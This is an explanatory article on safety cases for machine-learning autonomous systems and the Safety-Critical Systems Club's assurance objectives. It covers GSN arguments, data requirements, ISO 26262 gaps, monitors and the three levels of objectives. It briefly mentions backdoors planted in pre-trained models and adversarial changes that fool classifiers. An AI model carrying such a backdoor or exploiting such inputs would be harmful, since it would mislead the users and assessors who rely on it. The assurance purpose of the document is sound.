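# Safety cases for autonomous systems that use machine learning: assurance objectives for computation, architecture and platform

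## What a safety case is and where the three-level objectives come from

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. The organisation that builds or runs the system writes the safety case, and a regulator or independent assessor typically reads it before deciding whether the system may enter or stay in service. According to *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025), engineers have used safety cases for six decades, most notably in the nuclear, defence and automotive sectors, and the practice covers a system's development, deployment, maintenance and decommissioning.

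Self-driving cars, diagnostic software and other autonomous systems now contain components that learned their behaviour from data. Since 2019 a working group of the Safety-Critical Systems Club, a British professional network of engineers, academics, tool suppliers and regulators, has published safety objectives for such systems. An objective is an outcome that a developer must demonstrate with evidence, using any technique the developer can justify. The group looked for objectives at three levels: the computation (a learned algorithm with the software and hardware that run it), the autonomy architecture (the checks and redundancy around it) and the platform (the whole car or medical application).

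### Claims, arguments and evidence

A hazard is a condition that could lead to harm, such as brakes that do not respond. Risk combines the likelihood of that harm with its severity, so a regulator will tolerate a minor failure more often than a fatal one. Nick Tudor's article on drones in the Safety Critical Systems Club's newsletter, *Safety Systems* (May 2025), gives the European rule for large aeroplanes. No single failure may cause a catastrophic condition, and the average probability of such a condition must be of the order of one in a billion (10⁻⁹) per flight hour or less. For the most demanding class of drones below full certification, the European regulator allows probabilities per flight hour of up to 10⁻⁴ for "major" failure conditions, 10⁻⁶ for "hazardous" ones and 10⁻⁸ for "catastrophic" ones.

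Carmakers start from a looser definition of safety, the absence of unreasonable risk, which comes from ISO 26262, the main safety standard for electronics in road vehicles. The February 2025 issue of the Safety Critical Systems Club's *Safety Systems* reports that Torben Stolte, who works on Volkswagen's driverless shuttles, asked at a seminar how to define "unreasonable". He added that proving statistically that very rare events are rare would take billions of miles of driving, which nobody can do before launch. Developers who cannot measure safety directly have to argue that their system is safe.

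Such an argument starts from a claim, which is a statement about the system that could turn out to be false. Evidence is the material that bears on the claim, for instance test results, analyses or records from use. The argument proper is the reasoning that leads from the evidence to the claim. For an example, Alexander, Ashmore and Banks (2018), in *The State of Solutions for Autonomous Systems Safety*, invented a medical application that reads a patient's scan and gives one of three answers: take another image, start treatment, or all clear. A very small safety argument for it could run to three lines:

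1. Claim: the application is acceptably safe for diagnosing patients from the hospital's approved scanners.
2. Argument: it can harm a patient by giving a wrong diagnosis, or by giving one late or not at all, so it is enough to show that both are rare.
3. Evidence: error rates on images that the developers never handled, and records of timing tests.

Engineers often draw such arguments in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which gives each kind of element its own shape. Claims become "goals", steps of reasoning become "strategies", and items of evidence become "solutions". A solid-headed arrow runs from a goal or strategy to whatever supports it, and a hollow-headed arrow runs to the context in which it holds. Another of the club's working groups maintains the GSN standard and published its third version in May 2021. In GSN the three lines turn into seven boxes:

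| Element | Shape | Text | Arrows lead to |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1 (goal) | Rectangle | The application is acceptably safe for diagnosing patients from scans | S1, C1 |
| C1 (context) | Rounded rectangle | Images come only from the hospital's approved scanners | |
| S1 (strategy) | Parallelogram | Argue over each way the application can harm a patient | G2, G3 |
| G2 (goal) | Rectangle | Wrong diagnoses are rare enough | Sn1 |
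| G3 (goal) | Rectangle | The application returns every diagnosis within the time limit | Sn2 |
| Sn1 (solution) | Circle | Error rates on images that the developers never handled | |
| Sn2 (solution) | Circle | Records of timing tests | |

The drawing is longer than the prose because GSN does not let a strategy rest directly on evidence, so the author has to split the top claim into smaller claims and find evidence for each. An assessor can then question each box separately, asking for example whether S1 covers every way of causing harm, or what "rare enough" means in G2 when each wrong answer does a different kind of damage. Alexander and colleagues stress that no answer is always safe. A needless second image wastes resources and worries the patient, while a second image in place of treatment may cause a harmful delay. If the hospital buys a different scanner, C1 stops being true and G1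 loses its support, even though the software has not changed.

### How a learned component is trained and tested

The diagnosis component in that example is a neural network, and its developers train it by supervised learning. They collect images and attach to each one the right answer, called a label. The network is a function f with a large number of adjustable parameters, written θ. During training, a program feeds images through the network, measures with a loss function L how far each output falls from its label, and adjusts θ in small steps so as to lower the average loss over all n examples:

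(1/n) Σᵢ L(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ)

where xᵢ is the i-th image and yᵢ its label. Nobody writes down a rule for recognising disease. Whatever rule the network follows sits in the values of its parameters.

A network can fit its training data closely and still fail on new examples, so developers keep back some of the data, the test data, and measure performance on that. The Safety Critical Systems Club (2022) distinguishes a further set, verification data, for assurance work independent of the development team. The 2018 paper called this "validation data", a term that many machine-learning engineers use for data on which they tune a model. In 2019 the working group described verification data as "a separate data set", but from 2020 it loosened this to "separate, possibly overlapping". If an assessor tests a network on images from its own training set, the results partly measure how well the network has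 memorized them.

Reinforcement learning works without labelled examples. In each state of its environment, a program called an agent takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Training adjusts the agent's choices to increase its total reward over time. An agent learning to drive in a simulator might gain points for progress along a route and lose many for a collision. The reward can be partly random, and the agent may observe it only indirectly. Because the agent gathers its experience by acting, the division into training, test and verification data does not fit reinforcement learning neatly, so the working group later had to reword one of its objectives.

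### What counts as an autonomous system

The working group left "autonomous" undefined. It assumed that people can generally tell whether a particular system is autonomous, even though a general definition is hard to find, and it wanted to avoid "protracted and largely uninformative debates about definitions". It uses examples instead, mainly a self-driving car and a medical diagnosis application. The diagnosis application doesn't move or steer anything, so autonomy here depends on who or what makes a decision rather than on movement.

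Describing the working group's early thinking, Alexander and colleagues rejected the distinction between "autonomous" and "automatic" as not useful, and said that the group cared about systems for which it is currently hard to make a convincing safety argument. That test depends on the state of safety engineering as much as on the machine. *The Safety of Autonomy*, a 2024 article, uses a more common definition. It counts a system as autonomous if it can operate independently of human control, and so includes the Docklands Light Railway in London. Such railways have barriers to keep people off the tracks, signalling to control the trains, and good safety records. They would hardly qualify under the working group's test, because engineers already know how to argue for their safety.

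Without a definition, it is not always clear which systems the objectives cover. Suppose a developer says that the diagnosis application only advises a doctor. Alexander and colleagues say this claim is easy to make but hard to justify. The doctor needs an independent way of checking the advice, and an incident investigation must not automatically blame a doctor who departed from it. Doctors may also come to trust the application so much that they stop checking. The developer and regulator would have to decide together whether such a product needs the full set of objectives.

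### The working group and its editions

The club formed its Safety of Autonomous Systems Working Group while Uber, Waymo and Tesla were testing autonomous cars and DeepMind was developing diagnostic systems for hospitals. The public had already seen one of the dangers of sharing control between driver and car in a Tesla crash in May 2016. The group's members are volunteers from industry, government agencies and universities. Its first product was the survey of solutions that Alexander, Ashmore and Banks wrote in 2017 and published in 2018.

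Several decisions in that survey still shape the objectives. The members had seen earlier initiatives fail, "often drowning in a mire of complexity or vague generality", and adopted principles to avoid this. They would follow DO-178C, the aviation software standard, in stating objectives and leaving open how to meet them. They would not impose their own development process or repeat established safety practice, and they would cover security and ethics only as far as these affect safety.

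Alexander and colleagues also sorted the technical problems by difficulty. They thought engineers were close to being able to check whether the images encountered in use resemble those used in development. They saw no agreed way to set standards for independent testing of a learned model, since nobody could say how much independence is adequate or produce an accepted list of typical errors. They doubted that the last group of problems could be solved at all. They wrote that solving only the easy problems would probably not allow anyone to deploy anything of note safely. The diagnosis application was deliberately simple, and they concluded that if engineers could not show even this application to be safe, they had little chance of showing that cars are.

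The first edition of the objectives, *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems* (SCSC-153), appeared in January 2019. It covered only the computation level and left placeholder chapters for the other two. Alexander, Ashmore, Banks and colleagues (2019) said they started with computation because they wanted comments on one level before developing all three, and because they believed readers would find it the easiest to engage with. They labelled the document a "draft for discussion" and judged its objectives necessary but not sufficient for a safety argument.

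A year later the Safety Critical Systems Club (2020) filled in the architecture and platform levels. An undated draft leaflet for this edition, the Safety Critical Systems Club's *Safety of Autonomous Systems Working Group (SASWG)*, gives the number of objectives as 45. The group moved the objectives on adaptation, meaning changes to a computation after it enters use, from the computation level to the architecture level. It also reworded every objective as an outcome. "Data should be acquired and controlled appropriately" became "Data is acquired and controlled appropriately", which a developer can use almost unchanged as a claim in a safety case. Nobody had yet applied the objectives to an entire autonomous system.

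By January 2022 several projects had used them, and that experience produced the third edition, SCSC-153B. The Safety Critical Systems Club lists these changes to the objectives and their use:

- Platform objective PLT1-2 now reads "Acceptably safe behaviour for the platform is defined". With that clarification the group found its neighbour, PLT1-3, superfluous and dropped it.
- Architecture objective ARC1-2 now reads "Operational inputs inconsistent with training inputs are tolerated". The old wording spoke of training, test and verification data and so presupposed supervised learning. The new one also fits reinforcement learning.
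- A new chapter deals with tailoring, that is, matching the techniques used for an objective to the component's criticality level, a grade for how much harm its failure could contribute to. The 2020 edition had made no such distinction. An appendix illustrates a scheme with two grades for the computation level.

The group also expanded its discussion of fourteen objectives to cover new research. The 2022 introduction sets a stricter rule than the 2020 one, although the group's list of changes does not include this difference. Under the 2020 introduction, a developer could argue that an objective need not be considered at all for a particular application. The 2022 introduction mentions only the option of arguing that superficial coverage is enough.

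The fourth edition, SCSC-153C, is dated 2 February 2024. The catalogue entry for the Safety Critical Systems Club's *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems V4* (2024) repeats the 2022 statement of aim and scope and does not itemise changes to individual objectives. The visible change is that the group moved earlier editions' appendices, which compared the objectives with other guidance, into a separate document, the Safety Critical Systems Club's *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems* (2024). It explained that these comparisons had established confidence in the content. They match the 2022 edition, and the group will not update them when the other guidance changes.

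This fourth edition appears to be the last. According to the Safety Critical Systems Club's May 2025 newsletter, the group's work "culminated" in it, and a new Safe AI Working Group, launched at the club's 2024 symposium, builds on that work with a wider remit. The 2022 text remains in circulation. The club's web page *Safety of AI / Autonomous Systems Working Group* still presents version 3 as the group's guidance, and the University of York recommends SCSC-153B as complementary reading in version 1.1 of SACE, its method for autonomous systems in complex environments.

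### Scope and exclusions

The objectives are meant for any industry and concentrate on systems that use machine learning, which the group regards as the hardest kind of artificial intelligence to assure. Because the objectives are so broad, they are less precise. They repeatedly use words such as "appropriate" and "suitable", and the Safety Critical Systems Club expects each developer to explain and justify their interpretation of these words. Two developers can therefore meet the same objective to quite different standards, and an assessor has to judge the justification along with the evidence.

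The group left out general safety engineering and system engineering because it assumed developers would apply the existing standards for them. In the diagnosis application, for example, this excludes the conventional software that prepares an image for the network. The document covers very little law and regulation. In 2020 the Safety Critical Systems Club assumed that developers would identify their legal duties and comply with them as part of normal practice. The document also omits the details of certification, such as when to approach a regulator and what to provide, because these differ between industries.

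The objectives also do not cover staff competence or anything else that an organisation handles as a whole. The group expects a safety management system, the set of procedures a company uses to control safety across all its work, to cover these matters, and offers the objectives as a supplement to one. An aircraft manufacturer will already have such a system, but a young software company with an image classifier may not. That company would have to look elsewhere for guidance on who is qualified to label its scans or sign off its test results.

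## Why machine-learning components need objectives of their own

Since the working group had decided not to repeat established safety practice, a separate set of objectives makes sense only if existing standards miss something important about software that learns from data. The argument that they do runs as follows:

1. Engineers trust conventional safety software largely because they can trace each requirement down to the code and review it there.
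2. The required behaviour of a learned component is implicit in its training data, so nobody can review it in the same way.
3. Developers can measure its correctness only statistically, it can fail without any warning, and code coverage says little about it.
4. Standards for programmed software therefore leave gaps.

### From requirement to code

Software safety standards differ between industries, but *The Principles of Software Safety Assurance* (Hawkins, Habli and Kelly, 2013) identifies a few principles common to all of them. Engineers call these the "four plus one" principles because the one about confidence applies to each of the other four.

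| Principle | What developers must do | Example from Hawkins and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Define safety requirements that address the ways software can contribute to hazards | An infusion pump reads one keystroke as several and delivers 100 mL per hour instead of 10 |
| 2 | Preserve the intent of those requirements while breaking them down into detailed ones | An airliner fails to brake after landing at Warsaw in 1993 |
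| 3 | Satisfy the requirements | Poor software testing contributes to the loss of the Mars Polar Lander |
| 4 | Identify and mitigate hazardous behaviour of the software | On a Boeing 777 in 2005, software goes back to using a sensor that failed about four years earlier |
| 4+1 | Match the confidence they establish to the software's contribution to risk | The Boeing 777's primary flight computer needs the highest level of assurance |

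The Warsaw accident shows what breaking down a requirement involves. The aircraft, an Airbus A320, had to keep its thrust reversers and spoilers (panels on the wings that help it slow down) shut until it was on the ground. The software therefore allowed the reversers to open only with more than 12 tons on each main landing gear. It allowed the spoilers to open under the same condition, or if the wheels were turning faster than 72 knots. The pilots had banked the aircraft to allow for a crosswind, so only one landing gear carried weight, and its wheel slid on the wet runway without reaching 72 knots. Two of the 70 people on board died. The software had followed its specification exactly, but the specification did not match the requirement's intent. Because the conditions were written down, engineers could compare them with that intent and find the mismatch.

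### Requirements inside the data

Banks and Ashmore (2019), in *Requirements Assurance in Machine Learning*, invented a similar problem in which a drone must detect that it has landed on unprepared ground, where a switch on the wheels would not work. The designers feed readings from accelerometers, a laser altimeter and an airspeed sensor into a neural network, which classifies the drone as in the air, on approach, landing or landed. The written requirements don't specify detailed conditions, such as a weight or a wheel speed, and the training data take their place. Banks and Ashmore therefore treat training data as an abstract form of low-level requirements, the kind that tell a programmer how to implement a design.

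A reviewer can check every label in the recorded landings, but a finite set of examples does not determine what the network should do with any other input, because many different functions fit it. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, contrast such a set with a specification, which can cover infinitely many cases. They add that training does not count as verification.

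One objection is that developers can write requirements for learned components after all. Salay and Czarnecki partly agree, and would have them write two documents, a partial specification of behaviour and a specification of the data set. A complete specification allows exactly one output for each legal input, while a partial one may leave several open. For a function F that decides whether an image I shows a pedestrian, they give examples of three kinds of constraint:

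- A sufficient condition: if the image shows a standing figure with a head, a torso, two arms and two legs, F(I) = yes.
- A necessary condition: F(I) = yes only if the object is less than 8 feet tall.
- An invariant: F(g(I)) = F(I) for every image I, where g moves the picture one pixel to the right.

Developers can use such constraints to check data, guide training, test the finished model and catch violations in use. However, a person in a wheelchair may not meet the sufficient condition, and many objects under 8 feet tall are not people. The network still depends on examples for cases the constraints don't settle. The constraints also use terms that have no complete definition, such as "leg", which a program would have to recognise in an array of pixels to check the first constraint.

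Requirements for the data have similar limits. Banks and Ashmore took the seven properties that DO-178C requires of low-level requirements and derived nine areas in which developers need confidence in their data. For example, the data should reflect the intent of the high-level requirement, be free of bias, be sufficient, be consistent and include abnormal conditions. In the drone example, a very smooth landing in wet conditions could produce much the same readings as flight, so similar records would carry different labels. The designers might have to add another sensor. They would also have few recordings of landings with failed sensors, so they would need to generate some artificially. Ashmore, a fellow of Dstl, the British government's defence laboratory, suggests listing the cases behind a requirement and asking how each appears in the training data and in verification. He warns that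 data on some failures may be difficult or even unethical to collect. Banks and Ashmore regard their nine areas as necessary but do not claim they are sufficient.

A reviewer can therefore examine quite a lot, but has no full statement of what the component should do. Pre-trained models make review harder, because a developer who fine-tunes one (trains it further for a particular task) controls only the last stage of its training. In 2022 the Safety Critical Systems Club expected developers to justify any use of a pre-trained model, for example by obtaining it from a trusted source. It worried that someone might have planted a backdoor, meaning bad behaviour that appears only in very specific circumstances and that ordinary tests would probably miss.

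Large language models raise problems beyond backdoors. A company that builds on another firm's model usually cannot inspect the original training data, so any data requirements it writes apply only to the data it adds. The company can also give the model instructions in plain English, which a reviewer can read like explicit requirements, but the model's tendency to follow them is learned, so someone still has to test it.

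### Errors without warning

When developers test a classifier on images it has not seen, they measure the proportion it gets right, which the Safety Critical Systems Club calls "a statistical, rather than an absolute, measure of correctness". If the true probability of an error is p, the probability of finding no errors in n independent images is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls below 5% once p exceeds about 3/n. Ten thousand correct answers in a row therefore support, with 95% confidence, a claim that p is below 3 in 10,000, but only for images like those in the test. By the same calculation, a developer would need about three billion hours without a failure to support the aviation figure of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour.

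Alexander and colleagues drew a similar conclusion. In their diagnosis example, a single failure can cause at most one unnecessary death, but a vehicle may carry many passengers, so engineers need much higher confidence in it. They thought statistical techniques were very unlikely to provide that confidence, because of the volume of data required, and said that engineers would also need analytical techniques to examine the network itself.

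Salay and Czarnecki concede that programmed software also has an error rate, because it has bugs. But ISO 26262 has developers follow methods rigorous enough to keep that rate acceptably low, without requiring them to measure it. Many of those methods rely on a specification.

Conventional software can also fail silently. During the first Gulf War, a Patriot missile battery failed to intercept a missile that killed 28 soldiers, partly because an imprecise number conversion had made its software less accurate over time. The Safety Critical Systems Club claims only that learned components may have new ways of failing, or may fail in known ways much more often. It is particularly concerned about classifiers that give wrong answers with high confidence. A network might output a 75% probability that an image shows a cat and 13% that it shows a dog, which gives the rest of the system some idea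 of how uncertain the classification is. But slight, deliberate changes to an image can make a network assign a high probability to a wrong answer, so the rest of the system cannot rely on these probabilities alone.

The argument from code coverage is stronger. Testers of conventional safety software record how many of the program's statements and decision branches their tests have run. A typical neural network does the same calculations on every image, so a single scan may run almost every statement. Lennon and Ashmore (2017), in *Progress Towards the Assurance of Non-Traditional Software*, observe that engineers could train the same generic network software to perform two very different functions. The coverage figures could be identical for both. Researchers have proposed measuring which of the network's neurons the tests activate, but the Safety Critical Systems Club cautions that this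 is not directly equivalent to statement or branch coverage.

### The revised principles

Lennon and Ashmore proposed a revision of the "four plus one" principles for software of this kind. Their Principle 2 says that the detailed design must embody the intent of the safety requirements, and no longer mentions breaking requirements down. They also added a principle, "four plus two", for software that must behave in ways nobody can predict at design time. It says that developers should consider how changes in the software's behaviour will affect its environment. A diagnosis application that keeps learning from new scans would be a clear example of such software.

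Under the new wording, developers can argue directly from the data and the design of the network to the safety requirements, without inventing a layer of detailed requirements in between, but the argument is no easier to support. Two years later, Banks and Ashmore returned to the original principles and judged that, with the practices of the time, developers of learned components could adequately satisfy only Principle 1 and Principle 4+1. Developers could not specify the exact behaviour in low-level requirements, verify it fully, or predict it well enough to identify every hazard.

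The 2017 revision left Principles 3 and 4 unchanged. They are still right as goals, since a learned component must meet its safety requirements like any other. But they do not specify what evidence a developer should collect when there is no code to review. The working group's objectives on data, performance and test coverage provide that detail.

### What ISO 26262 loses

*An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) examined how machine learning affects the safety lifecycle in the car industry's main standard and recommended changes. Salay and Czarnecki extended this work in 2018 by going through every requirement in Part 6, which covers software development. They counted 83 methods. Going by their descriptions, 32 are good practice in design and coding, 10 help a system tolerate faults, 15 are for verification and 26 are for testing.

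They concentrated on verification and testing, which they called the "heart and soul" of safety assurance, and asked how many of these methods would still work if something were missing. For each of the standard's four risk grades they calculated a score:

S = Σ C(m) R(m) / Σ R(m)

Here R(m) is 1 if the standard recommends method m and 2 if it highly recommends it, and C(m) is 1 if the method still works and 0 if it does not. If a developer keeps one recommended method and loses one that is highly recommended, the score is 1/3. Averaged over the four grades, the scores were:

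| Situation | Verification methods left | Testing methods left |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but people can interpret the model | 50% | 52% |
| A specification, but people cannot interpret the model | 26% | 97% |

Without a specification, testers cannot derive test cases from requirements. If people cannot interpret the model, reviewers cannot use manual methods such as inspections and walkthroughs. Formal verification and static analysis also become harder to use, because somebody has to understand the implementation to make sense of the results. Salay and Czarnecki point out that a reviewer who can follow a pedestrian detector's logic might still spot a mistake without a specification, since everyone is an expert at recognising pedestrians.

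The table has no row for a component that lacks both a specification and an interpretable model, which is how Salay and Czarnecki would have described a neural network that detects pedestrians. A method could work for such a component only if it worked in both of the situations they scored, so at most 26% of verification methods and 52% of testing methods, weighted by recommendation, would remain. These percentages do not measure how many faults the lost methods would have found.

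The scores also leave out half of the 83 methods. Salay and Czarnecki discuss many of the omitted methods separately. They found that all eight coding guidelines, such as style guides and strong typing, are for people writing in a programming language and do not directly apply to a trained model. Three of them might still help developers choose a model that is easier to interpret, for example by keeping its complexity low.

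The Safety Critical Systems Club later compared its computation-level objectives with the 18 software requirements that Salay and Czarnecki had changed or added. It matched 15 of them to at least one objective. It assigned two others to the architecture level and left out the last, on splitting data sets, as specific to one approach. A match means only that an objective addresses the same topic, so a developer who meets the objective may not have made up for the lost methods.

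ISO 26262 leaves another gap because it deals with malfunctions, and a detector can miss a pedestrian while working exactly as built. In 2018 another automotive standard was being prepared to address such limitations, but Salay and Czarnecki noted that it did not set requirements for developing the software. Carmakers can now also use ISO/PAS 8800, a specification on artificial intelligence in road vehicles.

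### Relying on existing standards or a monitor

*The Safety of Autonomy* says that established safety principles, such as the need to search for single points of failure, still apply to autonomous systems, but that existing methods need additions. Only four of the nineteen computation-level objectives are about software and hardware, and the Safety Critical Systems Club expects existing standards to cover much of what they involve. For example, the code that runs a neural network can suffer an integer overflow like any other code, and the usual rules help to prevent it. New objectives are therefore needed mainly for data, performance, and the choice and behaviour of the algorithm, which the other fifteen cover.

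Putting a trusted monitor around a learned component can reduce the confidence engineers need in the component, but they still need some. Nuclear engineers have used similar reasoning at the Sizewell B power station in Britain, where a hard-wired system backs up the computerised one that protects the reactor. Hawkins and colleagues explain that engineers need less confidence in the computerised system because the two can fail independently. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote safety argument templates for autonomous systems in which a monitor accompanies a learned component. However, a monitor must have some way of recognising a dangerous output. In the diagnosis application, it would have to know the correct diagnosis, and the hospital would then have little need for the network. Banks and Ashmore make the related point that containing a learned component in this way could cancel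 out the benefits of using one.

### Justifying the use of machine learning

Developers could avoid all these difficulties by not using machine learning. The working group addresses this option in its first platform-level objective, PLT1-1: "All aspects of platform behaviour that are achieved using autonomy-enabling techniques ..." The Safety Critical Systems Club supports the objective on safety grounds, arguing that the techniques were immature and that developers should therefore use traditional ones wherever possible.

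To meet PLT1-1, a developer first has to find out where the platform depends on such techniques. One way is to tag each high-level requirement that will need them and carry the tags down as the requirements become more detailed. Another is to flag individual components and trace upwards to the behaviour they affect. In a self-driving car, this might link an image classifier to the car's ability to stop for pedestrians. The developer can later use the same links to support an argument about the whole car with evidence about the classifier. After finding where the techniques are used, the developer justifies each use, often on performance grounds, for instance because no traditional technique can do the job.

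PLT1-1 cites Salay and Czarnecki, who proposed a stricter rule. Before building a learned component, developers would have to assess whether they could acceptably program it, and program it if they could. The rule would allow machine learning for "Detect all pedestrians within 10 metres", because nobody can fully specify what a pedestrian looks like. It would not allow it for "Detect obstacles within 10 metres", since engineers can do that with radar or laser sensors and ordinary signal processing. Sometimes a developer can replace the first requirement with the second, because a car that avoids all obstacles also avoids pedestrians. That no longer works if the car cannot avoid hitting one of two obstacles and has to identify which is a person.

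PLT1-1 leaves more room for judgement than Salay and Czarnecki's rule. Suppose an engineer wants to replace an enormous lookup table with a small, faster neural network. The table is a complete specification, so Salay and Czarnecki's rule would favour ordinary programming unless the resulting program were unacceptably slow. Under PLT1-1, the engineer could argue that the gain in speed justifies the network, and an assessor would have to decide whether that argument was good enough.

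Avoiding machine learning where possible reduces the number of learned components, but the ones that remain tend to be the hardest to assure. Developers have the best reason to use machine learning when they cannot write a full specification, which is also when conventional assurance methods lose the most effectiveness. The club's argument that machine learning is immature will weaken as engineers gain experience, but experience alone will not give them a complete definition of a pedestrian.

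## The three levels and how they fit together

A developer who has justified using machine learning still has to build the learned component well, keep the platform safe when that component is wrong, and decide what the platform should do. The working group assigned these tasks to the computation, autonomy architecture and platform levels, respectively.

### What each level covers

The computation is the lowest level, where a learned component turns an input into an output. Work at this level is mostly fault prevention, which means keeping errors out of the component. The Safety Critical Systems Club distinguishes a computation from an algorithm because a computation includes hardware. If two cars run the same network on chips that store numbers with different precision, they use the same algorithm but perform different computations, and their outputs may differ slightly.

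The autonomy architecture connects computations to the platform. Developers at this level design for fault tolerance, which means assuming that sensors and networks will sometimes fail and arranging for the platform to cope.

The platform is the highest level, and work there concerns requirements for what the platform should and should not do and how it should and should not affect its surroundings. A platform is typically a single vehicle, rather than a swarm of vehicles or the navigation software inside one. A medical platform may include patient records, a scanner and communication networks as well as the algorithm that makes the diagnosis. The group avoided the word "system" for this level because engineers use "autonomous system" for both a whole car and a component that finds pedestrians in an image.

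The group's two standard examples divide up like this:

| Level | Main task | Self-driving car | Medical diagnosis application |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform | Requirements | The whole car | The whole application, including scanner and records |
| Autonomy architecture | Fault tolerance | Health checks on sensors; sanity checks on the planned route | Integrity checks on the image; use of several classifiers |
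| Computation | Fault prevention | Route planning | Classifying an image as benign or malignant |

Suppose the car's route planner proposes driving the wrong way along a one-way street. At the computation level, developers can make such proposals rarer by using better data or a better algorithm. At the architecture level, they can add a check that compares each route with a map and rejects the bad ones. But they will know what the check should look for only if someone has already specified, at the platform level, that the car may not drive against the traffic.

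In the diagnosis application, several classifiers might process the same image and vote on the answer. Each classifier is a computation, while the voting is part of the architecture.

### How requirements and evidence pass between levels

A platform can contain several autonomy architectures, each of which can contain several computations. For example, a self-driving car might have one set of checks around its route planner and another around its pedestrian detector.

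Requirements pass down through this structure. If the car must stop for pedestrians, its engineers can work out how early and how reliably the detector has to find them, and give those figures to the detector's developers. The Safety Critical Systems Club treats a component's required performance as something to decide at the level of the wider system. The computation-level objectives cover measuring that performance properly and showing that the component meets its requirements.

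Evidence from each level supports claims at the level above. Test results for the detector support a claim about the detector together with its checks, and that claim supports one about the car. Developers sometimes have to pass other knowledge up the levels too. The club imagines a diagnosis system that uses doctors' notes as one of its inputs. Its developers discover that the word "unusual" strongly influences one of its decisions. If they tell the doctors, the doctors may start writing their notes differently, and the system's inputs will then no longer resemble its training data. Whether to tell them is a decision about the platform, but it requires knowing how the algorithm behaves.

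Each level also has its own criticality. A low-criticality computation can be part of a high-criticality platform, for instance when a trusted monitor catches its errors. The club considers it highly unusual for a high-criticality computation to be part of a lower-criticality architecture. The architecture's checks would then be less trustworthy than the component they protect.

### The twelve projections

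Within each level, the group looked for objectives from several perspectives, which it calls projections. The 2022 edition has twelve projections and 44 objectives:

| Level | Projection | What it covers | Objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation | Experience | Training data, or the environment in which an agent learns | 4 |
| | Task | Requirements and performance | 7 |
| | Algorithm | Type of algorithm and its settings | 4 |
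| | Software | Code for training and for use | 2 |
| | Hardware | Processors for training and for use | 2 |
| Autonomy architecture | Tolerance | Faults, failures and wrong outputs | 5 |
| | Information provision | Recording and supplying information | 4 |
| | Adaptation | Changes after entry into use | 2 |
| Platform | Behavioural specification | What the platform should and should not do | 5 |
| | Interacting items | Things meant to work with the platform | 3 |
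| | People | Users, maintainers, bystanders and attackers | 4 |
| | Environment | Surroundings outside the developer's or operator's control | 2 |
| **Total** | | | **44** |

There are 19 objectives at the computation level, 11 at the architecture level and 14 at the platform level. Each identifier gives the level, the projection and the objective, so COM2-3 is the third objective in the second projection of the computation level. When the group dropped PLT1-3 in 2022, it left the number unused instead of renumbering the rest. Behavioural specification therefore runs up to PLT1-6 but contains only five objectives, although the introduction to that part of the 2022 edition still gives the number as six. The leaflet for the 2020 edition gives a total of 45 because PLT1-3 had not yet been dropped.

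The Safety Critical Systems Club's catalogue entry for the 2024 edition gives no total, so the figure of 44 is certain only for 2022.

The projections within a level follow a rough order. At the computation level, they run from the abstract (data and requirements) to the concrete (chips). At the platform level, they start with the platform's own behaviour, then cover the things and people around it, and then the environment, which the Safety Critical Systems Club describes as "most general, least predictable".

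### Where the levels came from

At the computation level, the group had the most existing work to choose from. It compared six published ways of organising the subject, including the revised "four plus one" principles of Lennon and Ashmore, a Google rubric for scoring machine-learning systems, and a safety argument for automated driving by Burton, Gauerhof and Heinzemann. At a meeting in York in April 2018, it chose a stack that J. M. Faria had presented at a workshop on software certification the year before. The group adopted the stack's five parts as its projections: experience, task, algorithm, software and hardware.

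The group then checked its choice by matching the other frameworks to the stack and listing whatever did not fit as "Not Addressed". This list included Lennon and Ashmore's principle about software with unpredictable behaviour and Google's tests for monitoring a system in use. The group judged that the other two levels covered both. It also matched the stack to six activities in ordinary software development and seven steps in a machine-learning project, and found at least one projection for each. The Safety Critical Systems Club concluded that the stack had no significant omissions, although its comparison left out one of the six goals in Burton's argument, that the component should withstand changes in the system around it.

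For the platform level, the group surveyed six more frameworks. Four were about road vehicles: Waymo's safety report, twelve safety elements from the American road safety regulator, and frameworks from the engineering firm HORIBA MIRA and from Uber. The other two were a body of knowledge from the Assuring Autonomy International Programme at York and a set of categories from a 2019 conference on AI safety. The group found none of them suitable, because some were too closely tied to one kind of platform and others covered system safety as a whole, while the group wanted to concentrate on autonomy. It therefore devised its own four projections and compared the six frameworks with them.

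The frameworks have 36 top-level elements in total. The group matched 19 of them to behavioural specification, eight to people, two to environment and none to interacting items. It left the other seven unmatched, mostly because they were out of scope or because other levels covered them. The group says nothing matched interacting items because existing frameworks discuss things outside the platform, such as roadside equipment, as part of the platform itself. It listed them separately because it considered them important enough for safety. This explanation is reasonable, but it means the interacting items projection is based on the group's own judgement rather than on the survey.

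The architecture level has the narrowest basis of the three, because the club found no obvious frameworks to compare it with and based it heavily on one paper. For each stage of a learned component's life, *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019) surveys methods of producing assurance evidence and sets out what developers should aim for. The club took from it a distinction between inputs that arrive in ordinary use, inputs that arrive because another part of the system has failed, and inputs from an attacker, which it addresses in ARC1-2, ARC1-1 and ARC1-4 respectively.

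Ashmore was also a member of the working group, so the paper is not an independent source. The Safety Critical Systems Club gives two other reasons for confidence in this level. The first is practical, since somebody has to consider how to protect a computation from a broken sensor and whether a monitor can reduce the confidence needed in a computation. The second is that the group later compared all its objectives with the York guidance and with UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous products. Those comparisons can show that other authors cover similar topics, but not that a separate architecture level is the best way to organise them.

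### Hard cases

Software may have to pre-process a scan before a network can use it, by rescaling it or filling in missing values. The group puts this step at the computation level, under COM1-2, when developers do it to training data, and at the architecture level when the platform does it to live inputs.

The two versions may differ. If one routine rescales the training images and a slightly different one rescales the hospital's scans, each may work as its programmers intended while the network receives images unlike those it learned from. Google's rubric includes a test that the system computes the same values in training and in use. The group has no objective specifically about this, though a developer might catch the problem through ARC1-2, which covers inputs inconsistent with the training inputs.

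Reinforcement learning complicates the division further. An agent may use a neural network to extract information from camera images before choosing an action. The club counts that network as part of the algorithm if it is integral to the agent. But it counts grouping a continuous reading, such as speed, into a few bands as pre-processing.

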